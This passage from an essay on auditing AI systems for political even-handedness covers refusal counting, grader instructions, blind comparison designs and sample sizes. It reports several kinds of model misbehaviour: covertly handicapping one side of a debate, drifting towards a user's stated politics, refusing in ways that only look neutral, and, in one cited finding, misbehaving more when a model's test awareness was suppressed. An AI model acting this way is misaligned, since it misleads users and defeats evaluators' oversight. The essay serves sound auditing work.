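with balance highest at the midpoint. An evasive answer could have perfect balance and still earn little or nothing, which discouraged the model from becoming even-handed by saying less to everyone.

Qwen's score on Anthropic's pairs rose from 82% to 98%. Its consistency of rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. The trained model had the best average of these last two measures under each of four graders, although one grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, put its consistency of rhetoric at only 45.2%. Instructions alone were less effective. Giving Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website made its rhetoric more consistent (50.8%) but lowered its helpfulness to 52.4%.

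This suggests that developers could substantially reduce unequal effort once they measure it. But the training defines balance as the midpoint between two slanted answers. If one answer is more slanted than the other, the model will learn a lopsided idea of balance, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. The midpoint may also be wrong when one side has better evidence. Nobody has tested whether the improvement carries over to debates where the model writes both sides.

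### Noise, refusals and the grader's instructions

An auditor can hold merit constant by keeping the facts the same and swapping the parties. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions of violations of international law in which one country attacked or mistreated another, then exchanged the countries' names. It had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, classify the act, rate its severity, defend the aggressor and defend the target. Invented countries and peaceful pairs such as France and Germany served as controls.

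Every model treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. The controls also showed how much two answers differ for no political reason. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average difference in depth of argument was 1.00 for the controls, compared with 1.18 for countries in conflict or tension. It was still 0.94 when only the opening sentence was reworded and the countries stayed the same. An auditor who finds one side's case shallower in a single debate may therefore be seeing ordinary variation.

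Some of the unequal treatment happened before any argument began. In 22.3% of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for one country, for instance by calling the events factually wrong, but accepted it for the other. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often refused both versions, which made it look even-handed but would have given a panel no help.

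Auditors can miss refusals because many discard them before scoring the answers. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice with questions about living or working with Americans and North Koreans who had mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the researchers included the refusals, the scores from most of their seven tools either barely changed or made the treatment of North Koreans look less biased. A polite refusal contains nothing offensive, and each tool scored one answer at a time, so none could detect that one group received more refusals. Only one word list showed a wider gap, because it counted the "can" in "can't" as a harmful term.

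Small technical choices also mattered. In a second set of questions, the refusal filter initially missed 20 refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. Without a correction, North Koreans would have seemed to receive 1.15 times as many refusals as Americans, instead of 1.76 times.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in completed answers, with a separate category for answers that begin with a disclaimer. An audit of debates should likewise separately count refusals, arguments with a warning, and arguments without one. Only an argument without a warning can contain a hidden handicap, and an auditor who mixed the three categories could penalise a system for being candid.

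The instructions given to graders can change the result too. *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, 2026) examined whose behaviour a model excuses and whose it blames. In one pair of prompts, colleagues repeatedly interrupt an employee in meetings, and the employee is Black in one prompt and White in the other. Han then replaced the racial labels with descriptions of each person's standing at work, and in other versions added evidence for or against the suggested explanation. For GPT-5.1, 12 of 32 apparent differences looked less robust after these changes.

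Han also gave graders three sets of instructions for the same answers. The average difference between prompts that varied only in the group label was 0.94, 0.66 or 0.34, depending on the instructions. An auditor who chose the instructions after seeing the results could make the same model look biased or nearly fair.

As a precaution, auditors can ask graders narrow factual questions and fix the scoring rules beforehand. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) did this in *Polistemics*, a test of how models explain political parties' positions. Three graders, all from different model families than the models being tested, answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's answer softened the party's language. For the panel's debate, a grader could say whether the case against mentions patients who never wanted the choice, without deciding whether the debate is fair.

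### Comparing a case with a better case for the same position

Abboud and colleagues could swap countries because their scenarios were fictional. An auditor can't do the same with assisted dying, because the reasons for allowing it differ from the reasons for forbidding it. If the auditor compares the two sides and finds one weaker, the cause could be less effort or a weaker position. A better audit would compare the debate's case against assisted dying with the strongest case against it that the auditor can get elsewhere. Both argue for the same position, so the position's merit can't explain why one is weaker.

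B is again the position under suspicion. The auditor has the system debate many questions and keeps its case for B from each debate. For each question, the auditor also gets a rival case for B. Readers see the two cases in random order, without knowing their origins, and choose the stronger one. If the same process produced both cases with equal effort, the debate's case should lose about half the time.

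The easiest way to get a rival case for B is to ask the same system, in a new conversation, to make the best case for B alone. If this case usually beats the one from the debate, the system could have argued B better there, since its abilities are the same in both. The comparison would catch a handicap that appears only when the system writes both sides, but not a leaning that weakens B in every context, as may have happened when GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far.

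Comparing the system's argument for B with one written by another company's system can reveal that kind of leaning, unless both systems share it. But the audited system may also lose because the other system argues better in general. To check for this, the auditor can make the same comparison for A. If the audited system loses 60% of the comparisons for each position, it is probably just a weaker writer. If it loses 50% for A and 70% for B, its weakness is concentrated on B.

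The comparison for A also helps with the first kind of rival explanation. A system may write worse whenever it has to produce two cases in one reply, which would weaken both cases without favouring either.

### The Ideological Turing Test

The third source of rivals is people who hold position B, who can also judge whether the system has understood them. Anthropic wants Claude to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which the economist Bryan Caplan named in 2011, by describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. In a strict version, opponents of assisted dying would read several cases against it, some by the system and some by fellow opponents, and try to identify which ones the system wrote.

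A debater can pass this test without making a full effort. All four of the panel's bullet points are things a real opponent might say, but a case can sound authentic and still omit the best argument. The auditor should therefore also ask adherents whether anything important is missing and whether they would be content for this case to represent them to the panel.

But adherents disagree among themselves. A disability-rights campaigner and a Catholic bishop may both oppose assisted dying yet consider each other's main argument irrelevant. The auditor should recruit from several groups and count an omission as serious only if many readers in at least one group name it. Some adherents may also prefer a rousing case to a sound one, so a few careful readers from the other side should check the evidence. Adherents may also recognise a machine's prose, so an editor could put every case into the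 same plain style before anyone reads it.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Comparing the debate's case for B with the best of several rivals can make B look handicapped when it wasn't. Suppose the auditor asks for ten separate cases for B and keeps the best. Even if the system made the same effort in the debate, its case there would be the best of the eleven only one time in eleven, so it would lose about 91% of the comparisons. Picking one rival at random avoids this. If the auditor wants to use the best of ten, they must do the same for A, and only a difference between the two loss rates would suggest a handicap.

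Length and tone need similar care, because a system can handicap a case by making it short or hedging it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) used 150-word answers and required a declarative tone in the one-sided ones. This stops readers from simply preferring the longer or more confident text, but it could also hide such a handicap. The auditor could make one comparison with the debate as the system wrote it, and another in which both requests set the same length. A system that loses only the first comparison probably gave B too little space or hedged too much.

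The wording of the debate question can also tilt the result. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports large shifts in stance across ten models when a question's premise or a contested term was changed. Changing the term alone reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. An audit on assisted dying should therefore include some questions that refer to "dying with dignity", some that refer to "doctors ending lives", and some in neutral terms. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which has instructions for writing such sets, advises against making one side's prompts more hostile or consistently describing the left in terms of compassion and the right in terms of punishment.

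Before trusting the readers, the auditor should test them with planted handicaps. These are easy to create because systems can slant text on request. When Phan and colleagues asked four models for covertly left-wing and right-wing answers, three produced clearly different versions for at least 94% of topics. The auditor could ask a system to write a case for B without its best argument, and see whether readers prefer the full version. If they can't tell the two apart, the auditor would learn little about the system from a loss rate near 50%.

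### How many comparisons an audit needs

Even without a handicap, the debate's case might lose 11 of 20 comparisons by luck. Let p be the true rate at which it loses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50%, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For p = 0.6, the top line is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 gives 13.9, whose square is about 194.

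| True loss rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |

A loss rate of 60% can conceal a serious problem. Suppose the system handicaps B in a third of its debates. Readers pick the fuller case 80% of the time in those debates and are split evenly in the rest. The overall loss rate is then

(1/3 × 80%) + (2/3 × 50%) = 60%.

If the system handicaps B in only one debate in six, the rate falls to 55%, and the auditor needs four times as many comparisons to detect the handicap.

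Comparing B's loss rate with A's takes more work, because both rates are uncertain. The auditor needs about 390 comparisons for each position to distinguish a 60% loss rate for B from a 50% loss rate for A. At five minutes each, these 780 comparisons would take roughly 65 hours to read, which a university group could manage.

These figures assume that every comparison is independent. Ten people who read the same two cases will tend to agree, so their verdicts provide less information than ten verdicts on ten different questions. Adding questions is therefore usually better than adding readers. If the correlation between readers is 0.2, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 194 to about 540.

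The auditor must also decide in advance which positions count as B. A system might handicap the conservative side of debates about assisted dying and the progressive side of debates about policing. If the auditor grouped positions by whether they favored changing the law, the two handicaps could cancel out.

### What an audit can miss

Graders may share the system's leanings. Comparing two cases for the same position reduces this problem, since a grader who dislikes B has the same reason to dislike both, but such a grader may still prefer the weaker case because it sounds more reasonable. Comparing an AI grader's ratings with people's helps show how far to trust it. In Abboud and colleagues' study, two people scored 50 pairs without seeing the grader's ratings. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.75 out of 1 with each other and 0.50 with the main AI grader. On the half of the pairs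 picked at random, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69.

Most of these tests consist of a single request and answer, while people often argue with a system for several turns and reveal their views as they go. *Framing the Narrative* reports that models moved towards the user's political side, liberal or conservative, when it was given in the user's biography. An audit with anonymous users would miss this, so some test debates should begin with a user who has already taken a position.

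A system may also behave better when it recognises a test. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model misbehaved modestly more in some tests when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising an evaluation. The increase mainly concerned misuse and obedience to harmful instructions, other results hardly changed, and none of the tests involved debates. Auditors still have a reason to imitate real requests. The 200 questions in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* come from Reddit posts, which should make them harder to recognise as a test than a list of mirrored prompts.

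Finally, developers often evaluate their own models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures whether its models follow its published rules. One OpenAI model grades the others on 596 short prompts covering 225 points, fewer than three per point. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, but Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously. In Anthropic's test, a Claude model graded Claude models. Two competitors' models still scored slightly higher, which is evidence against crude favouritism, but Anthropic also chose what to measure.

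### Who could run the audit

Phan and colleagues could repeat the test without asking permission because Anthropic had published its prompts and its grader's instructions. Universities and non-profit groups could audit debates in the same way, provided they test the service people use. Phan and colleagues had to add Anthropic's public instructions to Claude to imitate its website. An auditor who tested only the underlying model would miss a private instruction like the hospital group's ban on criticising doctors.

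Organisations on each side of a question are also well placed to help. A disability-rights group, for example, has a motive to examine the panel's debate and the knowledge to spot a missing argument. But it also has an interest in finding a handicap, so supporters and opponents of assisted dying could agree on the questions, the readers and the scoring before the audit starts. Neither side could then easily dismiss the result.

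Auditors have little legal support. Peters and colleagues say that two European laws, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, require assessments of AI applications that influence civic life and elections, but that no standardised audit exists. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A citizens' debate on assisted dying may also fall outside rules about elections. In the United States, the federal purchasing guidance leaves bias tests to the vendors. None of these rules requires anyone to check whether a system argues a moral position as well as it could.

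A panel's organisers should therefore assume that nobody has audited the debate in front of them. They can't make 194 comparisons in an afternoon, but they can ask the same system, and then a second one, for only the strongest case against assisted dying. If both replies contain a serious argument that the debate left out, the organisers can read it to the panel before the vote, though they won't know why it was omitted.
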